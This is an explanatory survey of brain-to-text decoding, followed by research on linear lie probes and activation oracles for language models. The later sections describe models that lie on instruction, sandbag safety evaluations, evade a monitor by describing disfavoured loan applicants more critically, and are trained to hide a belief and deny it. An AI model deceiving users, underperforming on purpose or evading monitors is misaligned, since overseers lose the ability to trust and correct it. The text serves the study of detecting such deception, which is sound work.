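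In three participants, a classifier using signals from the lower part of area 6v identified the word with above-chance accuracy in all seven conditions. For T12, it was 97.9% accurate when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% accurate when she imagined the movements. For T16, it was more accurate on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%).

A given word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the participant attempted, imagined, heard or read it, but the patterns for different words were closer together in inner speech than in attempted speech. Inner speech therefore looks like a weaker version of attempted speech. The two also differ in their average activity. At first the team had recorded each condition in separate blocks, so slow drift in the signals could have caused such a difference. They repeated the experiment with attempted and imagined words in random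 order, and the difference was still there. They called the direction from the inner-speech average to the attempted-speech average the "motor-intent" dimension:

$$v = \frac{c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}}}{\lVert c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}} \rVert}, \qquad x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Each c is the average recording for one condition, x is a single recording, and x_res is that recording with its component along the motor-intent direction removed. The classifier then confused attempted and imagined versions of the same word more often, but it identified the words about as well as before. The direction therefore carries information about whether the person is trying to speak, but little about which word they have in mind.

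The label for whole sentences was again the sentence on the screen. Each participant imagined saying it in the way they preferred, and the team trained a decoder on up to an hour of these recordings plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the live word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, it ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions with T15 and T16. Those sessions had only 15 to 29 test sentences each, so the rates are imprecise. In an offline comparison on identical sentences, attempted speech was easier to decode than inner speech for T15 and T16, and about as easy for T12.

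Higher error rates for inner speech could come from weaker signals, worse labels, or both. A cue can mislabel attempted speech too, but a lapse in inner speech is harder to notice. In one session, T15 was instructed to imagine only the movements of his mouth. The researchers learned from him afterwards that he had also imagined hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.

But the labels for inner speech can't be badly wrong, because decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech above chance in all three participants. Participants were visibly trying to speak in the training trials, so the decoders' success on inner-speech trials is evidence that the participants were imagining roughly the sentences they had been shown.

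### Thoughts without a cue

If nobody tells the participant what to think, there is no correct sentence to score against. Kunz and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which inner speech would have a predictable structure. In one, T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The team expected her to silently rehearse something like "up, right, up". Classifiers could distinguish sequences that differed in a single arrow, at any of the three positions, using neural activity from the two seconds before she moved.

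Planning the hand movements could also explain this result, so the team ran two comparison tasks. T12 made similar movements after seeing either one arrow, which needs no rehearsal, or a line drawing, which she could remember as a picture. The classifiers could not identify the directions above chance in either task. Decoding was better when the team told her to memorise arrows in words than when they told her to memorise them visually. The results for T16 were similar but weaker, and appeared only after the signal to move.

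In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. A decoder trained on cued inner speech then turned the recordings into number words. The team used a language model that scores each number without regard to its neighbours, because an ordinary one assigns a high probability to "four" after "three" and could produce a plausible count from a meaningless signal. The decoded numbers still rose during the trials, by 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16, and no such trend appeared in recordings of imagined sentences. This is good evidence that the participants were counting in words, but not that the decoder got each number right, since a perfectly decoded count would rise by 1 per word.

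The team also gave participants open prompts, such as to think of a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words after these prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what participants had been thinking.

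The team also used labels from cued inner speech to train a decoder to ignore private thoughts. They labelled attempted sentences with their phonemes and imagined sentences as silence. In offline tests, the decoder handled attempted speech as well as before and mostly produced nothing for inner speech. In a live test of a different safeguard, T12 unlocked an inner-speech decoder by imagining a keyword, "chittychittybangbang". The system correctly detected whether she had imagined it in 98.75% of 80 trials.

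### Stories heard in a scanner

With heard speech, researchers know which words reached the person's ears, but not whether the person paid attention or how they understood the words. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) tried to decode stories from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen from outside the skull. These changes take seconds, so each measurement mixes the effects of many words. The team recorded three people listening to stories for about 16 hours each. Adding training sessions brought diminishing returns.

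In their decoder, a language model generates possible next words, and a second model, fitted to the participant's own recordings, predicts the brain response each candidate would produce. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the actual scan.

The output is fluent but rarely uses the right words. In his notes on the preprint, Andy Matuschak gives the decoder's word error rate as 92–94%, and calls this measure misleading because the decoder is meant to capture the gist. In one test story, the narrator is barefoot and crying and has no wallet. The text decoded from the third participant includes "i was crying i didn't have my purse". For the same ten seconds, the first participant's text is about a stressed woman with anxiety, and the second's is about having no friends. Later the narrator admits she has no driver's licence. All three decoded texts mention driving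 at that point, and the third describes a woman who "has not even started to learn to drive yet".

Other decoded passages are just as fluent but wrong. When two women light cigarettes with their last match, one participant's decoded text describes objects being shot to pieces and another's describes a man filling a needle with blood. Readers can't tell from the wording that these passages are less reliable than the one about the purse. Machine-written explanations of activations have the same problem.

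Readers can easily find matches between a long story and any long text of a similar kind, so a few good examples are weak evidence that decoding works. For comparison, Tang and colleagues scored text that their language model had generated without using the scans for its content, and the decoded text was closer in meaning to the real stories. They also found that decoding needed the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and participants could disrupt decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

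### What the language model adds

Many decoders choose a sentence s for a recording x by combining two scores:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \big[\log p(x \mid s) + \lambda \log p(s)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the recording. The second is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence without brain data, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a recording is 10 times as likely under sentence A as under sentence B, but the language model assigns B 100 times the probability of A. With λ = 1, the decoder favours B by 10 to 1 and outputs it. If the recording contains no information about the words, the first term is the same for every sentence, so the language model alone determines the output, which is still good English.

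In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was happening in systems reported to turn electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of voltages on the scalp, into text. The study used public recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eye tracking showed which word the reader was looking at, and the model received 840 EEG features for each word. A small network passed these to BART, a language model trained on ordinary text, which wrote the sentence.

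The researchers trained one copy of BART on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both kinds of input. They repeated the experiment with two other language models, PEGASUS and T5. They measured BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence. In one of their two datasets, BART scored 13.69 when trained and tested on EEG and 14.22 when trained and tested on random numbers.

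They also found that earlier results relied on teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words instead of its own guesses when it predicts each word. To predict the last word of "the film was good", for example, the model would be given "the film was". This is normal in training, but in a test it reveals most of the answer. With teacher forcing, BART's score rose to 39.31 on EEG and 39.69 on noise. Across the three language models, teacher forcing multiplied the score by about 2.6 to 4.6.

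One film review described its subject as not particularly good but not monstrous either. With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise models produced identical garbled sentences, with words such as "good" and "but" in the right places. Without teacher forcing, the EEG model generated text about someone who "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and BART's word error rate on that dataset was 108%, worse than the 100% for an empty output.

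These results show that the models had learned to write typical sentences from the training set without using the EEG. They don't rule out that EEG contains information about words. After training on EEG, T5 scored about one point higher on real EEG than on noise in both datasets. That difference could come from a real signal, but Jo and colleagues give no error bars, and the T5 trained on noise came within a point of the same score.

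Larger studies give better evidence that recordings from outside the skull contain such information. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded single words from recordings of 723 people, made with EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better when people read than when they listened. Because the target is a single word, less of the result can come from a language model filling in missing words.

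*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading EEG-to-text systems still depend on teacher forcing in their tests, and that without it their output is too poor to assess. By contrast, *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), which decodes keywords from EEG and has a language model build a sentence around them, claims to recover information about specific sentences beyond what the language model supplies. Keywords are a more realistic target than full sentences, but the finished sentence still contains many words that were not decoded from the EEG.

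### From single characters to sentences

T15's decoder could produce words that were absent from its training data, but it had trained on whole sentences. In *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether single characters are enough for training. They worked in Mandarin with 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in the brain for medical reasons. Each patient heard single characters and repeated them aloud. The team trained classifiers to identify each syllable's opening consonant (the initial) and the rest of the syllable (the final), ignoring tone. They then tested the classifiers on whole sentences.

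For spoken sentences, the classifiers identified 59.5% of initials and 50.2% of finals on average. A search combined their probabilities into 20 candidate syllable sequences, and a language model turned these into a Chinese sentence. The best participant had a character error rate (like a word error rate, but for single characters) of 14.7% for spoken sentences, and the best rate for heard sentences was 21.8%. Two other participants had a harder test that included syllables absent from training. Accuracy on those syllables fell by about 5 percentage points for initials and 15 for finals. The best character error rates for these two participants were 36.1% for speaking and 31.1% for listening.

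For the test sentences, participants heard each character separately, with a one-second gap before the next, and spoke each one in its own three-second slot. The decoder was therefore given the start and end of every syllable, which the decoders for T12 and T15 had to infer. The result supports generalisation to new combinations of syllables, but not yet to connected speech.

The choice of language model also made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues gave the candidate sequences to several models and compared the results for the seven participants with usable candidates for spoken sentences. An off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters had an average character error rate of 104.8%, which fell to 35.9% after special training. A conventional method, similar to the software that converts typed syllables into Chinese characters, had an error rate of 49.3% using the single best candidate.

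But this language model could not make up for a missing signal. The team left five participants out of the speaking average because fewer than 10% of their candidate sequences were good enough, a level at which the language model could rarely reconstruct the sentence. In the EEG result, by contrast, replacing the brain signal with noise barely changed the score.

### Sound in the recordings

A decoder can also depend on its input without decoding brain activity. In *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals* (2020), Roussel and colleagues examined recordings from people speaking and listening, and one from a rat hearing sounds. Several contained patterns that closely matched the sound, especially in the high-gamma band and above. High-gamma activity is a standard input for speech decoders, and its frequencies overlap with the pitch of the human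 voice. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* summarises the suspected cause as vibration that the wiring turns into electrical noise.

A decoder trained on such recordings may rely partly on sound that leaked into them. It could score well on new sentences from the same person, because those recordings contain the leak too, and then fail for someone who can't make a sound.

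The check compares the frequencies in the audio with those in the neural recording. For each pair of frequencies i and j, one calculates how strongly the audio at frequency i and the neural signal at frequency j rise and fall together. This gives a matrix of correlations C. The contamination index is the average over matching frequencies:

$$c = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} C_{ff}$$

Researchers then shuffle the rows or columns of the matrix many times and recalculate the index each time. If the real index is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, sound has probably leaked into the recording. In *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*, this test flagged one channel on three recording days, and the researchers replaced its signal with the average of its neighbours. Yuan and colleagues ran 10,000 shuffles for each participant and found no significant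 contamination. This is reassuring because their participants spoke aloud, but it doesn't rule out a small leak.

Researchers can also test directly for sound leaking into the recordings. Mass General, the Boston hospital, suggests recording from connector pins that are not attached to the brain, and using vibration sensors. With inner speech, the participant's voice cannot leak because they are silent. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, the researchers removed the three trials in which the participant had spoken by mistake. For the trials with sound, they tried to decode the words from electrodes in a different brain area, which should also have picked up any leak, but could not.

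### Controls for a decoder

The noise control replaces the brain recording with random numbers of the same size. Feeding noise to a decoder already trained on brain data tests whether it uses its input. Training a second decoder on noise from the start shows what score is possible without any brain signal. Both tests are useful, since the first decoder may fail on noise simply because the input differs from its training data. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) reports that Jo and colleagues also recommend testing without teacher forcing and giving confidence intervals and effect sizes for the advantage over noise. The noise control doesn't detect contaminated recordings, though, because a decoder can use the leaked speech to score better than it would on noise.

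Shuffled pairs keep the real recordings but break their link to the labels. Kunz and colleagues shuffled after decoding, scoring each decoded sentence against another trial's correct sentence and repeating the shuffle thousands of times. Shuffling doesn't change the decoded sentences, so their fluency can't explain a better score on the true pairs. As Kunz and colleagues point out, this test is still easy to pass. A decoder that repeated the correct sentence five times would have a word error rate of 400%, worse than printing nothing, and would still beat its shuffled version. As with probes, ordinary shuffling can't rule out simple correlates such as sentence length, so shuffling among sentences of similar length is better.

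A language-model-only baseline produces text without brain input, as in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. It should be trained on the same sentences as the decoder. Otherwise the decoder can score higher just by reproducing the style of the dataset, as the EEG models did when they produced Wikipedia biographies in place of film reviews.

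## Probes trained to detect lies in language models

A speech decoder has good labels because the participant reads a sentence and tries to say it. Labels for a language model's activations can be just as good when they record what a text is about. Labels for lying are harder to trust, because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes, and perhaps also on what it is trying to achieve.

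### Concepts with easy labels

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of detecting a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a model's activations. They used 500 concepts and two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the positive examples were replies GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and the negatives were ordinary replies from the Gemma models. The test set also had hard negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense. Anyone can check these labels by reading the text, without knowing what the model believes.

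The simplest method did best. Like Lu's correctness probes, it uses the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples as its direction. With 144 training examples per concept, its average AUROC was 0.942, not significantly different from a linear probe's 0.940.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored only 0.695. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. A language model then writes a description of each direction. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from these descriptions, so an SAE could score badly because its dictionary lacked the concept or because the description was wrong. When they ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to choose the best direction in the dictionary, the score rose to 0.917, which suggests that much of the problem was in the descriptions.

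A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so these numbers are weaker evidence about activations than they seem. The probe was also among the worst methods for steering the models towards a concept, though it was among the best at detecting one. Still, the comparison suggests that simple supervised methods are good enough when the labels are sound. If a lie probe fails, its training pairs are a more likely cause than its simplicity.

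### Building a lie probe

Many lie probes follow a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers insert a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into a conversation as if the model had written it. An instruction before the statement tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person making statements about the world or a deceptive one. The reply is identical in both cases, so any difference in the model's activations on it must come from the instruction.

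The researchers record the activation at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Leaving those out cuts the statement off before it is complete, so the probe can't simply detect whether it is true. They then fit a linear probe to predict which instruction preceded the reply. A new reply's score is the probe's average output over its tokens, and the detector flags the reply if that score exceeds a threshold, commonly set so that only 1% of honest replies exceed it.

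The label in this recipe records an instruction, not a lie. In the whale example, the model "says" something true even when the instruction tells it to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how well the two labels agree when a model writes its own replies. Suppose half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive under them. The instruction then matches whether the model lied in a share of cases equal to

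$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

If the model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels agree in 80% of cases. The other 20% are honest replies labelled "deceptive".

Even so, the probes did well on deception that was quite unlike the training data, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. In one scenario, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Another scenario tests whether models deliberately underperform on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code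 that sets the threshold. With that corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%. A wrong threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks replies, so AUROC can't reveal this kind of error.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. But the Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and a less sensible choice of layer could matter a lot. Researchers often pick the layer with the best score on held-out training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead used a separate set of deceptive role-play to choose the layers for two of the probes they retested. This led them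 to layers 22 and 36, whereas the usual method would have led them to layers 4 and 5, near the input.

### What counts as a lie in Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains honest and lying replies from open models, and the lies differ in what they are about and why the model tells them.

The simplest setting is instructed deception, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* A user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) contains an instruction either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answers incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The study uses four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters,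 each with about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 conversations in this setting.

This rule is better than using the instruction alone, because it excludes cases where the model answered truthfully despite the instruction. Like Tyagi and Heimersheim's filter, it also excludes false answers that come from ignorance. But it infers the model's belief in one conversation from its answers in another.

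Other settings give the model a different reason to lie. In the harm-pressure settings, a user announces a harmful purpose, and the model either picks a different answer than it does under neutral conditions or denies knowing the answer. In the "convincing game", the model claims the opposite of its established self-description. The benchmark also includes models trained to lie.

Results vary widely between settings. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's team found that detectors' balanced accuracy was close to chance in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so chance is 50%. Detectors did especially badly when the conversation itself didn't reveal the lie. But Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game with the standard probe on Gemma 2 9B.

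### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

Chughtai, who had worked on the original probes, later questioned whether anyone could test them properly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for this requires cases that are clearly strategic deception and others that clearly aren't, and they argue that researchers don't yet have such cases.

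Some apparent deception may be reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence an opponent and would play differently if she expected a different reaction. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A harder case is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. This could be a plan to evade the monitor or just a habit that training reinforced.

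To distinguish strategic deception from a reflex, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too. They would have to investigate each case rather than rely on a labelling rule. Otherwise, a test could penalise a good detector of strategic deception for ignoring reflexes.

Another doubt is whether a model is lying when it says something false in a role-play. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues (2025), the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also narrated its posture and its unwavering gaze. MASK's rule counts this reply as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.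 When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that asking about a prompt's realism may itself make the model suspect that the prompt is artificial. The same doubt applies to the trading-bot scenario, where the original probes had done well.

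A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and rarely changed its answer under ordinary questioning. But after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to describe itself as Gemini again. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't produce the same persistence as the original prompt, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following instructions. They conclude that the original prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, even though Gemini says something else in other conversations.

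This bears directly on the rule in Liars' Bench. The risk that a request to deceive will change the model's belief seems small for a statement about geography, since the request gives the model no reason to revise its belief about where a city is. The risk is larger for the convincing game, where the lie concerns the model itself and the prompt may be its best evidence. Smith and colleagues say a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does.

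### The written chain of thought as a label

Smith and colleagues considered several remedies and judged them useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements the model knows are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. These are easier to elicit, but researchers still need to know what the model believes in that conversation and decide whether fiction counts as false. Another is to study agents that misbehave unprompted, for example by cheating on coding tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than words alone, but there are also more innocent explanations to rule out. A third is to train on simple lies and hope that the probe generalises to strategic ones. This might work, but testing it would require examples of strategic lies, which researchers lack.

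The most direct remedy is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, its answer can be labelled deceptive with little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which still rely on written reasoning for their most sophisticated deception.

A dataset labelled from the chain of thought counts deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. And since every positive example contains a written plan to deceive, a probe could learn to detect talk of deception, and a test set labelled the same way wouldn't reveal this. The problem could get worse, because future models might do more reasoning within a single pass through the network, or reason in a form that people can't read.

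Another option is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known trait. But training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the falsehood, or it may have learned to say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

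They then trained 13 models of their own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that reason in writing. For each type, they wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model make small corrections. They then trained the model on the corrected replies without the prompt. One resulting model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the speaker is female and writes "allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the gender and should deny this, and then does so. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the model acts on it in a task unrelated to lying.

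The detectors did worse with these better labels. The two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 when the same Qwen models, before the extra training, told lies that a prompt had asked for. On the model organisms, the medians were between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three was a new probe that reads activations after the model has answered a follow-up question about whether it lied. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

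Cooney and colleagues also tested the four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that all four tended to do better on more capable models. So the drop on the model organisms doesn't just show that probes fail on strong models. The researchers conclude that detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but could be useful alongside other auditing tools.

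Their reply to Smith and colleagues is therefore only partial. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only models whose lies show up somewhere. It would exclude the most important case, a model that hides its belief everywhere.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Even if every label is correct, a probe may learn something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully and does so. In every training pair, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the probe could learn to detect either one.

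Jayabahu built a game that separates the two. A system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter it is about to write doesn't reveal the bit.

A probe trained only on ally trials gets exactly the same data whether the researcher calls the label "true bit" or "prescribed answer". The two interpretations agree about allies and disagree about rivals:

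| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score if the probe reads the truth | Score if it reads the prescribed answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |

On rival trials, each true 1 is a prescribed 0 and vice versa, so switching labels reverses every comparison behind the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

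A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 on rival trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.99 as a probe for the prescribed answer. The 0.01 is not by itself evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit. The second set of probes had labelled rival trials and about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

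Despite this ambiguity, a probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. In two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer, ally-trained probes still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training data doesn't determine whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, as an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows most clearly. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and another on ally trials under a different prompt, then tested both under the second prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

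The perfect scores are limited evidence, because the bit appears in the prompt and a probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

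The remedy also has an awkward requirement. It needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught yet.

### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for similar confusions in eight existing probes. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Half of the dataset's 8,916 replies come from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Under this definition, a falsehood told in character can be a lie, whereas Smith and colleagues leave that question open. Von Klinski's team justify the definition on safety grounds, since a user receives the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a part.

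Most of the probes seemed to work at first, but a probe could score well by recognising the prompt, because every false reply came after a prompt that set up a character and every true one came after an ordinary prompt. The researchers therefore inserted both replies after the character prompt. The table below gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight probes and a new one the team built. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

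| What the training pairs contrast | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
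| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the test in the last column, the model might have to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. Most of the probes rated "[11]", which has the right brackets but the wrong sum, as more truthful than "(13)". Only one of the eight existing probes scored above chance on this test, and it ranked every pair the wrong way round in another. Post-training teaches models both to be honest and to follow instructions, which may be why the probes confuse the two.

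The new probe is also linear but differs in its training data, which includes questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so that the false answer both follows instructions and is the likely one. The team designed this data so that the probe would pass their own tests, so they don't find the score of 1.000 surprising. The results on the characters are better evidence, because the probe had not seen the characters in training. On all three models, it scored at least 0.900 with either arrangement of prompts.

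There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and on two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt. The team also discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the assistant believes the true answer in every example, and the results can't show whether the new probe follows truth or belief. Lu's tests on confidently held wrong answers suggest that this difference can matter.

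### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues instead take the failures to show that deception is too varied for one probe. They think organisations should decide which kind worries them and build a probe for it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of instructions. Some targeted particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or evasion, and others just reworded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets.

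The standard probe's average AUROC was 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Using the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a part of MASK where models lie about well-known facts under pressure. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. On the convincing game, where the standard probe was already nearly perfect, the gain was 0.001.

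But the average of 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each winning probe by its score on the test data. Someone monitoring a deployed model would have to choose a probe in advance. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that this is possible when the type of deception is known, since the probe matched to that type often beat the standard one. Probes trained on examples from the test scenarios did much better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so well-chosen instructions only partly make up for a lack of relevant examples.

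Natarajan and colleagues also take the large effect of the instruction pair as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive. That is possible, but a probe that detected obedience or some other effect of the prompt would be just as sensitive to the wording. Von Klinski and colleagues found confusion between truth and instruction-following, which makes this a serious alternative.

### What an auditor would need

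A lie probe requires access to activations, which AI companies are reluctant to give outsiders. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this access helps compared with more data or larger probes. They trained small neural networks on the instructed-deception conversations from Liars' Bench. Every network received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. Some also received information about the probabilities of the words in the reply, and some received activations, starting from the layer closest to the output.

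That last layer provided nearly all the benefit of access to activations. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one layer and 100 conversations did slightly better (0.92) than one with 3,000 conversations and no activations (0.90). An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when data was plentiful.

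Full access also helped more with Mistral than with Gemma. Probes that used only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Anyone who based a rule about access on tests of Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

These figures are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed deception but 0.67 on the harm-pressure settings and the convincing game. When a model under harm pressure chose a wrong answer, the probes performed at chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Training on more instructed lies didn't improve detection of the other kinds. For probes with access to activations, it lowered the average score on those kinds by 0.015 to 0.028, perhaps because the probes learned more of what was specific to instructed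 deception.

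## Activation oracles tested on models with implanted secrets

A lie probe only detects lies, and to detect anything else researchers have to collect new labelled pairs and fit a new probe. An activation oracle is a more general tool, a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English as input and writes an answer. Auditors would most like to use it to find out what a model is hiding, but nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, so researchers test oracles on models they have trained to keep a particular secret.

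### Putting activations into a prompt

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the basic design in 2024 as LatentQA and used it for a narrow range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a much wider mix of questions and gave them their current name.

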